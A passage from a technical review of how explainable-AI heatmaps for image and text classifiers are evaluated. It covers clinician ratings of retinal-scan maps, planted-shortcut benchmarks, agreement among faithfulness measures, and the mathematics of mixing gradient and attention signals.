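Grad-CAM clearly beats attention rollout when it explains a single class, but loses to it when averaged over classes. Much of the gradient signal's advantage seems to come from targeting a specific class, although the switch to absolute gradients may account for some of the drop. Adding attention didn't clearly help, since gradient attention rollout tied with Grad-CAM on deletion and scored slightly lower on insertion. The model classified only 57% of scans correctly, and Poolpol and colleagues caution that the ranking may not carry over to stronger models.

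### What clinicians preferred

In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) asked eye specialists to judge heatmaps from a transformer that classifies retinal scans. One of the methods fused Grad-CAM with token similarity, which scores each patch by how much its embedding differs from the image's average. Token similarity isn't an attention signal, so this is indirect evidence for mixing gradients with attention.

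In the first phase, an ophthalmologist and an AI specialist from the research team rated 100 maps per method from 0 to 4 for visual quality and anatomical plausibility. In the second, 21 ophthalmologists rated three methods on ten scans, also from 0 to 4, for how well the highlighted regions fitted the model's diagnosis. TRAST, the researchers' own method, uses token similarity from early and late layers. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients in a more elaborate way.

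| Method | First phase, mean | Second phase, mean | Second phase, ratings of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAST | 3.32 | 2.49 | 61.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.04 | 1.67 | 24.3% |
| Fused map | 3.04 (product), 3.20 (weighted sum) | 1.41 | 20.5% |

The fused map ranked near the top in the first phase and last in the second. In the second phase, its difference from Grad-CAM++ was borderline (p = 0.051), but TRAST was clearly better than both. The fused map did worst on macular holes, averaging 0.88 across all ratings, and best on drusen (deposits under the retina), averaging 1.98.

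It is hard to tell what this means for a mixing coefficient. Maliagkani and colleagues don't make clear whether the second phase used the product or the weighted sum. The specialists also didn't rate plain Grad-CAM, which is part of the fused map and had scored only 2.57 in the first phase. The two first-phase reviewers disagreed about the mixing rule, with the ophthalmologist preferring the product (3.19 against 3.03 for the weighted sum) and the AI specialist preferring the weighted sum (3.36 against 2.89 for the product).

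The more important limitation is that the ratings measure plausibility, as Maliagkani and colleagues stress. The specialists were judging agreement with the diagnosis, yet they preferred TRAST, which uses no class score and would produce the same map whichever disease the model diagnosed. Maliagkani and colleagues suggest that smooth, anatomically coherent maps look more convincing than sharp ones with stray highlights. Tuning λ on such ratings could therefore favour smooth maps whether or not they reflect the model.

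### Planting the evidence

One response to these problems is to build a test in which researchers know what the model uses. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier at each step. As classifiers rely more on the block, a good explanation should give less importance to the real content of the images. The tested method, which scores concepts instead of pixels, followed this trend closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

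Similar tests exist for text. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) scores attribution methods on whether they detect words that a classifier has learned to use as shortcuts. One of these methods multiplies an attention head's effect on the prediction by its attention weights, much like the product methods discussed earlier. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead uses a grammar parser to label the relevant words automatically. This takes less work but makes the test weaker, because it assumes that the model uses the grammatically relevant words.

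Planted evidence is the strongest available test, but it has limits. A correlation across 11 classifiers describes average behaviour, so it doesn't show whether an adaptive coefficient is right for individual images. A solid block is also unusually compact, so the test may favour signals with sharp peaks, and a λ that suits a block may not suit evidence spread across a whole lung. Nishankar and colleagues report that two existing benchmarks built from synthetic images, FunnyBirds and CLEVR-XAI, have not been used to test attention-based methods.

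Researchers who propose an adaptive coefficient could train two classifiers on the same images with coloured blocks added. The block's colour would match the class in one training set and be random in the other. The researchers would first remove the blocks from test images to confirm that only the first classifier depends on them. They would then compute explanation maps for both classifiers on the original test images. A faithful map should highlight the block for the first classifier but not for the second. Attention might highlight it for both because it is conspicuous, and a useful selector would then give attention less weight. Repeating the test with a faint tint over the whole image instead of a block would show whether the selector also works when the evidence is diffuse.

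### Looking for agreement

Another response is to use several measures and trust the results on which they agree. Sarpong and Commey recommend this in their checklist and ask researchers to report the disagreements too. They cite work in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

Agreement is convincing only if the measures can fail independently. *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, found that five faithfulness measures ranked methods in much the same way, while infidelity and one other measure correlated with none of the rest. If five measures have pairwise correlations of 0.9, they carry about as much independent information as this many separate ones:

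5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 1.1

Measures can also agree because they share a flaw. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately meaningless map that beats real methods on existing measures. It gives nearly every pixel the highest score, so multiplying the image by the map barely changes the image or the model's confidence. Fake-CAM therefore scores well on both average drop and average increase. Some of *Fusion-CAM*'s advantage on these two measures may have the same cause, since its maps cover more of the image.

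A paper that proposes an adaptive coefficient should check whether at least one removal test, one sign test and one test with planted evidence agree. It should plot each measure against fixed values of λ and mark the selector's result on every plot. If the curves peak at different values of λ, readers can see how far each value falls short on each measure. Averaging the measures into one score would hide this and require a choice of weights. The plots would also make it easy to spot a selector that improves only the measure it optimises, as FAMPE's largely did.

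### Matching the measure to the question

A third response is to accept the disagreement and choose the measure by what the map is for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) classifies explanations by what they compare the prediction with and how broad a category they explain. For example, a map that explains why a classifier predicted "malignant" may not explain why it predicted "malignant" rather than "benign".

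For comparisons between classes, the mathematics of mixing gives a definite result. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradient signals for two classes and a the attention signal, which rollout makes identical for both. With the same λ and the same scaling constants, the difference between the fused maps is:

[λg₁ + (1 − λ)a] − [λg₂ + (1 − λ)a] = λ(g₁ − g₂)

Attention cancels, and any λ above zero gives the same ranking. If a selector picks a different coefficient for each class, the difference becomes:

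λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + (λ₂ − λ₁)a

Suppose a patch has an attention score of 0.6 and no gradient for either class. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.5, its score for the first class minus its score for the second is −0.18, so the map shows it as evidence for the second class only because the coefficients differ. A paper proposing an adaptive coefficient should therefore use one value for all the classes it compares on an input.

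Naming a purpose narrows the choice of measure but does not settle it. A developer looking for shortcuts in a classifier needs a faithful map, but still has to choose a fill, and the breast MRI results show that a bad fill can make every method look random. Researchers should state both the purpose and the measures in advance.

If the purpose is to help doctors check a model, a better experiment would count how often they accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones when shown maps made with a fixed or an adaptive coefficient. Faithfulness scores and plausibility ratings don't measure this directly. A more plausible map could even make doctors' decisions worse by making wrong predictions look well supported. Maliagkani and colleagues leave the effect of their maps on clinical decisions to future work.
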